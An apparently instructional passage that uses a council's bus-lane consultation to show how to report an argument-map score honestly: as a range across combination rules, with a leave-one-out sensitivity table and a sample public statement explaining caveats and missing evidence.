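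Nobody can calibrate the bus-lane map's score, so it is more honest to give a range and explain what the range depends on. If a calibrated probability were available, leaving it out would deprive readers of useful information.

Being even-handed doesn't settle how much space each side should get. On the bus lane, supporters would get 50% of the space if it were split equally, 53% if it were divided by number of people and 40% if it were divided by number of comments. Equal space seems fair for a disagreement about values, such as how much parking matters. It can mislead on a factual question if nearly all the evidence is on one side, because readers may assume the evidence is evenly divided too.

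### A bus-lane report without "56%"

The council can replace the single score by calculating the result under each of the five combination rules that use the ratings, then repeating the calculation with one argument removed at a time.

| Arguments on the map | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Without the pilot | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Without the planners' forecast | 0.50 | 0.50 |
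| Without the neighbouring town | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Removing the neighbouring town changes the result most, so the report should tell readers to look there first. The council could publish something like this:

> **Will the new bus lane shorten average journeys in its first year?** The evidence so far doesn't settle this. The city's pilot found shorter journeys, but a similar lane in a neighbouring town changed nothing. Planners expect fewer cars, which is a weaker reason to think the lane will help. Residents rated these arguments, and the council combined the ratings in five ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 favours neither side, the results ranged from 0.50 to 0.57. These figures are not probabilities, because nobody has checked scores like these against what happened with other bus lanes. The neighbouring town's experience affects the results most. Without it, they range from 0.66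 to 0.86, and without the pilot, from 0.35 to 0.46. The pilot and the town's figures come from separate traffic measurements. The newspaper report on the pilot uses the pilot's own data, so the council did not count it as further evidence about journey times. The planners may also have used that data. If their forecast adds nothing to the pilot, the result is 0.50 under all five methods. Of the 750 people who commented, 400 support the lane and 350 oppose it, but they may not represent the whole city. Many of them disagree about whether faster journeys are worth the loss of parking and delivery space, which the council will have to decide because traffic data can't answer it. The assessment of journey times could change with information about whether the neighbouring town enforced its lane (an unenforced lane is a poor guide to this one), whether roadworks near the pilot route ended just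 as the pilot began (which could explain the shorter journeys), or what happened to journey times in other cities that built similar lanes. The council has asked the planners and the neighbouring town for their data and will update this page when they reply. Residents can add missing evidence to the map.
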